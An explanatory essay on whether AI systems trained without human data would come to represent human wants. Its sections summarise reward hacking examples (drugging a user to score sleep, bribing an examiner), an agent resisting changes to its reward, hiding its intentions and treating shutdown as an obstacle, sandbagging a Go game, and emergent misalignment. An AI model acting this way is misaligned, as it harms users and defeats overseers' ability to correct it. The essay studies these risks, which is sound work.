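Lee and colleagues' plan still ends with a small body of human text. To do without that text, a developer would have to replace everything it provides. This was easy for AlphaZero, because chess comes with a world to act in, a score, and an opponent that improves along with the learner. A system meant to run a laboratory or plan a dinner would need much richer versions of these, along with a lot of computing power and a way for people to give it tasks. Developers have parts of all this, but human wants could be reintroduced at almost every point.

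### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for trying to train a general system without human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that AI has little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that an agent that only imitates people can't discover what nobody knows. They want agents to learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program to check them.

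Human data now seems to limit AI less than Silver and Sutton feared, since the leading systems in mathematics started from human text and have gone far beyond it.

Their proposal also involves people. In a footnote, they point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of its experience. Their imagined health assistant would follow a user's sleep and exercise for months. Before recommending a gym, it would predict how the user's heart rate might change and what the user might say. An assistant that did this well would probably represent some of the user's wants, even if it had never been trained on web pages.

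Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a more radical plan. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no human data, which might rediscover language for itself. The company has raised $1.1 billion, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it had no product. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

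### A world to learn in

Silver plans to put agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. He wouldn't tell WIRED what the simulations might look like, but the company is hiring people to build them, according to a job listing on Fast AI Jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*.

Good simulators exist for board games, video games and some robots, but not for offices. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

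Sutton now doubts that simulators are the way to train such a system. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the "big world hypothesis" he shares with Javed, his former student, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. For example, an agent that has mastered a simulated kitchen may never have encountered limescale, a loose handle or a cat on the worktop. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

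One of Silver's own arguments supports Sutton. Silver told WIRED that a language model released among people who believed the Earth was flat would go on believing it, because it couldn't interact with the world to find out. But an agent trained in a simulation with a flat Earth would have the same problem. The objection has less force if the simulation only has to teach general skills and the agent learns the facts later. Cowsik and colleagues' distinction between universal structure and contingent information suggests splitting learning in this way, though they have tested it only in tiny models.

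A simulator can also reveal a lot about people. If its rooms have door handles a metre from the floor, chairs and locks, an agent could work out roughly how tall the usual occupants are, that they get tired of standing, and that they want to keep some people out. Designers could leave these things out, but then the agent would learn less that would help it work in an office.

Training in the real world removes the need for a simulator, but it is slow, and it exposes the system to people, whose wants and needs it might learn to represent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that real environments are often hard to reset after a mistake, and that learning from scratch by trial and error may be impractical.

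### Video and sensors instead of text

A cheaper option is to let the system watch before it acts. Zhu defines a *world model* broadly, as a learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Many world models estimate

p(next observation | history, action),

the probability of what the system will observe next, given what it has observed and done so far. Ordinary video doesn't come with a record of actions, so some systems also learn to work backwards. If a kettle is on the worktop in one frame and under the tap a second later, the model infers that somebody moved it.

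Video contains at least as much evidence about people as text does. Nvidia's 2025 report on Cosmos, a family of world models, divides the training footage by subject. Hands manipulating objects made up 16% of it, driving 11%, other human movement and activity 10%, and scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint 8%. Nature made up only 20%. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then froze the network and trained a readout to predict what someone filmed in a kitchen would do a second later. The readout outperformed earlier systems built for that test.

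The kitchen result shows that information about people's immediate aims can be decoded from a model trained only on video. If a woman's hand is moving towards a knife, a model that represents what she is reaching for will predict the next frames better. Her deeper wants are harder to infer from video. She may be cooking for a friend she hopes to win back, which a silent video might not reveal. But video is good evidence of some needs that people rarely write down, since it shows how often they drink, rest and put on a coat.

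If a developer removed the people from video data, most of what remained would still be footage that somebody had chosen to shoot, so it would show more sunsets and puppies than drainpipes. Fixed sensors such as weather stations avoid this problem, but they would teach a system very little about how to act because they don't record anyone acting. Developers are instead moving toward data that includes people. Zhu lists first-person recordings of people among the promising sources of data for general agents, because they show how actions change the world.

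### Societies of simulated agents

Perhaps the agents could give each other enough to learn about. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues at the venture capital firm EQT Ventures, compares Ineffable's approach to evolution. The first animals had no intelligent beings to imitate, and survival was their only feedback. In a simulated world, agents that competed, traded and reproduced would keep creating new problems for each other. They might also develop a language. In a discussion of his work on the Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that small groups of people have invented grammatical languages from scratch. But nobody has yet shown that a simulated society can produce a generally capable agent.

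If one did, its agents would probably have wants, but these needn't resemble ours. Suppose the agents run on stored charge, never sleep, and reproduce by copying themselves as adults. They would want charge, and might lie, bargain and keep promises to get it. To bargain well, they would have to track what other agents wanted. But they might have nothing like a parent's love for a child, and might not understand why anyone would want to rest. Such an agent could be very good at inferring wants in general while knowing nothing about human ones. When it met people, it might at first expect them to want charge too.

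Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about natural abstractions, and how much such an agent's concepts would overlap with ours depends on who is right. Trade and threats seem likely to arise in any society of agents that need scarce things, while a sense of humour seems much less likely.

Silver told WIRED that simulations would let researchers see how agents behave towards others, including less intelligent ones. This would be useful evidence, but agents might treat weaker neighbours well only because those neighbours were worth trading with. Human preferences would also enter through the researchers' choices, for example if they ran a thousand societies and kept the kindest because people like kindness. Like Cowsik and colleagues' choice of settings, that choice would convey very little about what people want, though it could still affect how the agents behave.

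### A reward

Researchers can reward a simulated animal for surviving, but people want an assistant to do more than survive. Silver and Sutton object to the usual method, in which a person judges an answer without seeing its consequences. An expert might reject a recipe that would have made a delicious cake. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment after the agent acts, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty.

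They list dozens of possible signals. Several, such as sales and "likes", reflect what people want. Hunger and health measurements are closer to needs. Others, such as speed and energy consumption, needn't involve people at all. A single signal wouldn't produce an assistant that can take on any task, so they suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. In the simplest version, the reward would be

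r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is a measured signal and each w is its weight. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might give weight to heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Learning then happens at two levels. The agent changes its behaviour to increase r, while the user's feedback changes the weights so that r better matches what the user is satisfied with.

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to have a large effect here, and a rough calculation supports them. Setting 100 weights to about one part in a thousand takes roughly 10 bits each, or only 1,000 bits in all. But the weights would then be a compact record of what the user wants, so the system would contain a human model even if the agent had started from random numbers. The calculation also assumes that the signals already measure the right things.

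In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but thinks the proposed rewards would make it dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives a capable agent a reason to pressure the user into giving good feedback. Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward doesn't help either, in his view, if every setting rewards something harmful.

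He also argues that a trained agent may pursue something other than its reward. People avoid addictive drugs that their brains would reward them for taking, because they don't want to become addicts. An agent might likewise resist a change to its reward function that conflicted with what it had come to want.

Silver and Sutton say that people could correct a bad reward gradually. An agent told to make paperclips would change course when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that trial and error works only while the agent can't foresee the corrections, because a good enough planner would treat being switched off as an obstacle and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

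Byrnes's examples show that simple measurements are easy to cheat, but they don't prove that every reward function is dangerous. He thinks a safe one probably exists. A reader suggested in the discussion that developers may have to solve reward cheating anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes expects them to fix the cheating they can see, as they do now, which would leave any cheating that an agent conceals.

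In public talks, Sutton has questioned whether AI needs to share people's goals. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports his case for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Byrnes's essay contains a reason to doubt that mutual benefit would be enough to secure cooperation. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

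Byrnes also argues in the essay that someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but this alone doesn't make the observer want to join the queue or make sure Ahmed gets his ice cream. An agent trained by reward could therefore represent human wants and use them in its plans without pursuing them. Language models are different, Byrnes says, because pretraining turns predictions of what people write directly into behaviour. They pick up some ordinary decency by imitation, along with much else. A system trained without human data would need another source for that decency.

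### A curriculum

A chess program can learn by playing against a copy of itself, but a program can't learn plumbing that way because plumbing has no opponent. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, people still design the environments agents train in, define the tasks, write the programs that check the results, and plan the order of the lessons. Each of these choices reflects what somebody wants the agent to be able to do.

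The article describes how a company called Induction Labs tried to hand part of this work to a model. The model explored a computer terminal, choosing for itself which commands to try, and reached up to five times as many different states as a model with a fixed strategy. The company then trained a world model on this experience alone, and that model simulated a terminal better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did.

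That stage of training used no human data, but people supplied the terminal, and its design reflects their needs. Its commands can prompt for confirmation before deleting a file, because users delete things by accident and regret it. Variety is also a poor guide to what is worth learning. An agent could reach new states forever by creating files with random names, much as Cowsik and colleagues' generator could have filled its output with random bytes. Their reward solved this problem for short programs, but nobody has shown that it would work in an environment as complex as an office.

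A self-made curriculum might also make agents better and better at a game of their own that has no connection with useful work such as medicine or engineering. Developers who steered them towards that work would be putting human wants back into the curriculum.

### Computing power

Evolution produced general intelligence without a curriculum or human data, so researchers have used it to estimate how much computing such a process might take. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons evolved had performed a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

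For comparison, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 10²⁴ operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. Cotra's figure is about 10¹⁷ times larger.

That gap could close sooner than its size suggests. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* describes a Google DeepMind analysis projecting that the world's effective computing power for AI could grow about tenfold a year through better chips, more efficient algorithms and more investment. If the effective computing used for a single training run grew at that rate from Olmo 3's level, it would reach 10⁴¹ in about 17 years. It would take less time starting from the level of leading developers, who already use far more than Olmo 3 did. The 17-year figure is only an illustration, because the projection extends the past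 decade's trends and covers all the world's AI computing, not single training runs.

Evolution was probably an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Its only feedback was whether animals survived and bred, and it didn't select for intelligence directly, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust a network after every few actions. But Cotra's total covers only the nervous systems, and a developer would also have to simulate the world around them. Generating experience can easily take more computation than learning from it. AlphaZero needed far more chips to play its games than to train its network, even though a chessboard takes very little computation to simulate.

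Computing power carries no information about human wants, but developers who are short of it have a reason to use human data. Silver aptly compares this data to a fossil fuel. The data is hard to give up because a few trillion tokens of text contain the results of a great many experiments that an agent would otherwise have to repeat.

### Giving it a task

If all this works, how would anyone give instructions to an agent that understands machines, materials and bargaining but has never encountered a human language?

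Specifying a goal is fairly easy in formal domains. A mathematician can state a theorem in the language of a proof checker, and an engineer can specify the strength and weight of a beam. The agent needs no information about why anyone wants the proof or the beam. So a system with no representation of human wants could be very useful wherever people can write down exactly what counts as success.

Most work in the human world isn't like that. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) notes that the reward functions of such agents are written in code, not in natural language. The host planning a dinner for six would have to write a program that scores dinners. It could easily count empty plates, but guests also finish food they don't enjoy, out of politeness.

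The host could instead answer yes or no to the agent's suggestions. Each answer conveys at most one bit, so 20 answers can pick out one plan from about a million (2²⁰). But this works only if the right plan is among the million, and an agent from a world without guests may not have thought of it. Demonstrations convey more, so the agent could watch other dinner parties and try to infer what the hosts were aiming at. It would then face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem without the assumptions about people that humans share, and might mistake a side effect, such as dirty dishes, for the purpose of the party.

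Teaching the agent English is more promising. It may already have concepts for kettles and pouring, and it could learn the words "kettle" and "pour" by seeing them matched with objects and actions. "Enough", "comfortable" and "fuss" are harder. What counts as enough food, for example, depends on how hungry the guests are and how they would feel about running out. Teaching the agent these words properly would also teach it about human wants.

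A developer in a hurry would probably connect the agent to an ordinary language model, which could turn the host's request into a reward. Only the agent would then have been trained without human data, because the language model would bring in everything it had learned about people from text. The language model would also have to detect when one of the agent's unfamiliar plans was something the host wouldn't want. Without the language model, the host would need to list every requirement, as the early alignment writers feared, and could easily forget to mention Maya's peanuts.

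## Would a system that acts among people learn their wants anyway?

Suppose a developer trains a delivery robot in simulated buildings with no people in them, then puts it to work in a real block of flats. At first it has no information about human wants. But it can't open doors, so it depends on residents to let it in, and it keeps learning from which deliveries succeed. To do the job well, it has to learn how residents react when it rings, knocks or waits. It's less clear whether the robot must also learn what they want.

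### Why a capable agent must predict its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. They describe the environment with transition probabilities, which are the chances that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. One example would be the chance that the resident of flat 7 opens the door when the robot rings in the evening.

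A goal in their framework is a sequence of sub-goals (collect the parcel, reach flat 7, hand it over) or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent also has a *failure rate* δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Given only the choices the agent makes for different goals, an observer can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

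|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the robot has to ring at flat 7 ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, that the resident opens at most r times or that she opens more than r times. If she opens 70% of the time, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a competent robot chooses it. "More than 7" has only a 38% chance, so for r = 7 the robot switches to "at most 7". An observer who sees the robot switch at r = 7 can infer that the probability of her opening is about 0.7. A robot with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, and bets over more rings give a finer estimate.

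With a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate for an event of probability 0.5 is off by at most 0.24 at depth 11 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. But for a rare event of probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent's choices are compatible with treating the event as impossible. A robot could therefore be very good at long tasks without having learned that one ring in a hundred wakes a baby and angers a parent. Reducing the bound to 0.001, a tenth of the event's probability, would take goals about 22,000 steps deep.

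Richens and colleagues also prove that *myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action, don't need a world model. For example, a robot that only has to choose the best way to get a door opened now can learn that ringing works better than knocking without learning how often either works.

The main theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Most of these assumptions fail when a robot works among residents. Residents change jobs and sleeping hours, which changes the probabilities, and once a resident moves away, the robot can't get back to a state in which that person opens the door.

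The result may still hold when some of its assumptions are not met. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the same procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A delivery robot also has a narrower job than the agents in the theorem, which can pursue every goal up to a certain depth. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) extends the argument to agents that achieve only a limited set of goals, and finds that they must have a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those goals. The robot would have to predict what residents do when it rings, but not how they behave in situations unrelated to its deliveries.

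### What the robot can't see

The original theorem doesn't cover hidden variables, and a resident's wants are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, so nothing can be inferred from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. For example, let P be the probability that a resident opens the door after a ring. If a perfect agent would rather bet on three opened doors in a row than on one unanswered ring, then P³ is at least 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68.

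Whether this extension covers wants depends on how the goals are phrased. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state of the world, even where the agent can't observe it. If the robot's goal were "leave the resident satisfied", it would have to learn how its actions affect satisfaction, even if it could never tell whether it had succeeded. But a delivery company would more likely reward something its computers can record, such as a parcel scan. Cifuentes points out that when goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without learning the underlying probabilities.

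In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a result that fits the robot better, because it concerns predictions of what the agent will observe and requires good performance only on average. Suppose two residents live behind identical doors. When the bell rings at noon, one opens 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish them, it must bet the same way on both and will be right half the time on average, whereas a robot that remembers which resident is which will be right 90% of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore have a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

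The same reasoning applies to a single resident whose circumstances change. If a nurse opens her door at noon in most weeks but never when she is working nights, a good robot has to keep track of which kind of week it is. It would then store something closely related to her need for sleep, though perhaps only as a record that she hasn't answered at noon since Monday.

Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Suppose one man answers the door because he wants his parcel, and his neighbour answers because he wants the ringing to stop. As long as both answer equally often, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart to do its work. If it left parcels on the mat and sent a message instead of ringing, the first man would come out and the second would stay inside. But a robot that never tries this can do its job well without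 learning the difference.

### From reactions to wants

The theorems establish that a sufficiently capable robot represents residents' reactions, at least in the *implicit* grade, because an observer could compute the probabilities of those reactions from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

The robot could predict what residents do without explicitly representing what they want. It could store its predictions in a table, with a row for each resident, hour and action. The residents' wants would be only implicit in that table, like the smoker's in the molecular simulation. Even a complete table would leave open which wants and which failings produced their behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

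But a large table is a poor way to learn. With 500 residents, 24 hours and 20 possible actions, it has 240,000 entries, and to fill them in the robot would have to ring most residents' doorbells at most hours of the day. If it instead stored five numbers per resident, such as how much they mind noise and how much they want their parcels, it would need only 2,500. Those numbers would also help it predict reactions it has never seen, for example when the lift breaks and it has to ask people to come downstairs. Limited memory and experience therefore favour decodable variables that resemble wants, as they do in text predictors, but none of the theorems guarantees that a system will learn such variables.

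If the robot did learn variables that describe people's wants, it would probably use them, but not necessarily to satisfy those wants. For example, if it learned that one man hates noise, it might ring his doorbell nonstop until he opens the door.

### What agents learn about their partners

Experiments with artificial agents support part of this view. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup together. It played with many simulated partners, some quicker at preparing ingredients and others at serving. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, and it was rewarded for the cooking. It was not explicitly trained to model its partners, but linear probes could read the partner's speed at each job from its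 memory, and the probes became more accurate as a game went on.

When the researchers took away the agent's power to assign jobs, its memory held much less information about its partners, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Knowing who is quick at serving is of little use to an agent that can't act on it. Similarly, a robot that leaves every parcel in a locker gains less from learning about residents than one that can choose when to ring.

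Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own square of the kitchen. These agents still adapted to how competent their partners were. They delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner.

Such learning can carry over to real people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play a cooking game entirely with simulated partners, which had learned by self-play in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. When it played with 73 people, it predicted their movements better than chance. The researchers also trained a readout to estimate, from the agent's activations, how far along in training a simulated partner was. When the agent played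 with people, the readout's estimates loosely matched how much experience with the game they reported.

So an agent that has never encountered human data can predict some human behaviour, though these two studies found representations of speed and skill, not of wants. Zhang and colleagues write that their agent captured a partner's broad level of skill but not detailed, individual intentions. This may be because both cooks are always trying to deliver soup, so tracking what a partner ultimately wants can't improve the score, just as representing whether its opponent wanted to win couldn't have helped AlphaZero.

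In an older and much simpler experiment, a human's wants did affect the agent's reward. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) placed an agent next to a simulated human in a small grid world. The agent earned reward by collecting apples, but if it took too many, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could stop this by switching on an electric fence. The fence reduced the agent's reward at every step it was on, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the human got angry.

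Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples of the agent's activations to detect whether the human's preferences were satisfied. It ranked a satisfied case above an unsatisfied one 93% of the time. The figure was 80% for a classifier trained on the raw image of the grid and 79% for one trained on the activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples. The agent thus seems to have learned about the human's preferences because they affected its own reward.

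In terms of the four grades, the preference was decodable, and the agent probably used it to time the fence, although Wichers didn't test this by altering the activations. The agent certainly didn't pursue the preference, since it learned when the human would be angry so that it could keep the apples. The simulated human is also far simpler than any resident. His anger depends on how many apples the agent has taken, so the agent could do almost as well by counting apples as by representing what he wants.

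### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot can also learn about people from the places they live in, without seeing them react. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot could work this out from the state of the room. Alice has been walking around it for some time and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it. The robot can learn much less from the carpets, because they would look the same whether or not she minded walking on them.

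In a made-up example, an Alice who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on one crossing in ten, so it has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of surviving 50 crossings. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase after 50 crossings is therefore strong evidence that she cares, because it is nearly 200 times as likely if she does than if she doesn't.

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes Alice's wants by a list of weights, θ, on features such as the number of broken vases. For any θ, it can calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room in its present state, s₀, by adding up all the histories that end there:

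p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds the result to the reward Alice specified. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference more directly, by treating the state of the room as the person's choice from all the states the room could have been in.

In small grid worlds, the algorithm avoided the vase and also worked out tasks that nobody had mentioned. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, so it picked more. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot put the remaining battery into the train when needed, while two methods that only penalise side effects let the train stop.

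Unlike Wichers's agent, this robot pursues the wants it infers, but only because its designers put them into its reward. They also gave it an exact model of how its world worked. They supplied the list of features too, so it never had to discover that "broken vase" was a useful category. The robot also assumed that Alice usually does what serves her wants when much is at stake, which let it avoid the problem of separating her wants from her failings. Without such assumptions, a robot might treat an intact vase as no more significant than a dry patch on the ceiling.

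Even with this help, the algorithm made mistakes. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot wasn't given Alice's starting point, it considered routes that went past the vase, and avoided breaking it. The algorithm also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has had only a few minutes to pick them, but not if she has had all day. In the test with the train, the algorithm inferred that she disliked batteries, because the room would end up in nearly the same state whether she wanted to get rid of a battery or run the train.

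The method is weakest for needs that nobody has to work to meet. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need but didn't put in the atmosphere. A robot that looks for the results of human effort would not infer that people want the oxygen to stay there. Many other needs do leave traces in a building, such as a ramp beside the steps.

A delivery robot rewarded only for successful deliveries has no such algorithm, and its training gives it no reason to work out why a building has a ramp. It would learn to connect ramps with slow answers to the doorbell if this helped it decide how long to wait. The building contains plenty of evidence about wants and needs, but the robot will learn from it only as far as doing so increases its reward.

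### Systems that never meet anyone

Neither argument applies to a system confined to Go or to formal mathematics. If a Go program needs a world model, the model only has to cover stones, rules and replies, and in self-play the replies come from a copy of the program. A theorem prover needs to predict which steps the proof checker will accept. An empty Go board shows no effects of anyone's daily life, and although mathematicians chose the axioms, that choice gives little evidence of what they want outside mathematics.

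Whether a system learns what people want depends on its reward as well as its subject. If a company rewarded its Go program for keeping customers subscribed, the program would gain from predicting when a beginner is about to give up, and might start losing on purpose. A theorem prover rewarded for papers that referees accept would gain from learning what referees find interesting. Both would still be working on purely formal problems, but their rewards would depend on how people react.

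## Is a system that models human wants safer than one that does not?

A model of human wants makes a system safer only if the system also acts to satisfy those wants, which it may not do. A delivery robot with information about which resident hates noise can use it to avoid disturbing him or to harass him. Some researchers would therefore rather build AI with as little information about people as possible. Such an AI would be worse at deceiving people, but someone would have to tell it everything that people object to.

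### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make alignment researchers more optimistic. He was addressing Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that human values are hard to put into a machine. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky describes someone whose mother is trapped in a building. They wish for her to be farther from its centre but forget to ask that she arrive alive. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

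Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a very intelligent AI would *understand* human values. He thought it had overestimated the difficulty of *value specification*, producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that understands human values might still fail to provide this, because it might lie or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether throwing a mother out of a building is a good way to save her, and Barnett thought its answers to such questions were nearly as good as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 *cared* about the answers.

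Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to put the wish into the AI's preferences, and they have no reliable way to put anything there. He argued that a complicated wish makes this harder and more dangerous than a simple one would.

Another participant suggested that GPT-4 had made the wish much shorter, since a program could now ask GPT-4 what is good. Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. This objection is fair, but it concerns how good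 the advice would be, and the system would still need a reason to follow it.

Soares estimated that choosing what an AI should aim for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and he doubted that GPT-4 had solved even that. Knowing that a driver with a flat tyre and a passenger in labour should call an ambulance is easy. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that stay good when a powerful system pushes them to extremes. Most plans that people think up and that look good are good, but many of the plans that a superintelligence selects for looking good may not be.

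Barnett asked for a concrete prediction of something models would be unable to do. Soares proposed training a model on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent the idea of aiming such machines at whatever people would want after careful reflection.

Another commenter pointed out that the two sides were also using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, which GPT-4 could report, as could a random person. MIRI meant what people would conclude after far more moral thinking than anyone has done, including about situations nobody has imagined. Working that out would take new moral ideas, which the commenter thought would be about as hard to produce as new science.

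Barnett's sense is nearly always enough for planning a dinner. He was mainly thinking of AIs with limited tasks, and he seems to have been right about them, since a host no longer has to write a program that scores dinners. MIRI's sense matters more for a system too powerful for anyone to correct later.

Some researchers have since become more optimistic than Barnett was. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that pretraining gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values, and that AI is improving gradually enough for developers to learn from their failures.

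Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, which is astronomically easier than typing all of Shakespeare but still more than the monkeys will manage. In their view, an AI's drives come from a tangle of internal machinery, and something in it that loosely resembles kindness would not be close enough.

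The analogy holds only if training finds good drives about as randomly as monkeys type. But developers can test a model and retrain it, and Tice and colleagues made misaligned choices much rarer by training models on documents about well-behaved AIs. Nobody knows, though, whether such gains would last in a model with far more power.

### The odds that training finds the wants

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how a model that represents human wants could come to pursue them without anyone planning it. Suppose developers train a model on ratings from crowd workers. The ratings measure what looks good to a worker, which is only a proxy for what people want. But if the model already has a compact representation of human wants, it can use that to predict most of the ratings. Training might then build the model's behaviour around the wants themselves.

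This would work only while the ratings were too noisy to reveal the difference. With enough clean ratings, a model does better by predicting the workers' ratings, including their mistakes, such as a preference for false reassurance. The ratings also have to be good enough to point towards human wants. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

A made-up calculation shows how narrow the window could be. Suppose what looks good and what people want differ in one rating in 20. Because the model already represents the wants, give them a head start of 1,000 to 1 as the explanation of the ratings. If workers choose what looks good to them 90% of the time, the average evidence from each revealing case is

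(0.9 − 0.1) × log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76,

and the head start is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. About four revealing cases would cancel it, so 80 ratings would be enough. If the workers are so careless that they choose what looks good only 55% of the time, it takes roughly 340 revealing cases, or 6,900 ratings. Developers use far more ratings than that. The head start would last much longer on subjects that the ratings rarely touch, as freedom and love probably were for Christian and colleagues' reward models.

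Wentworth gave this route a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned AI if pretraining does yield a simple representation of human values. He put the chance of that condition at 70%, which made the overall chance roughly 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term. His main worry was that developers who keep whatever seems to work would select systems that only appear to work. But he thought success by this route would be unusually valuable, because an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without passing on an error that grew with each generation.

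### What misaligned models still know

Further training can also make a model stop acting on what it knows. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how, after 6,000 such examples, a model starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. They judged 20% of the answers to eight selected questions misaligned, and 6% of the answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

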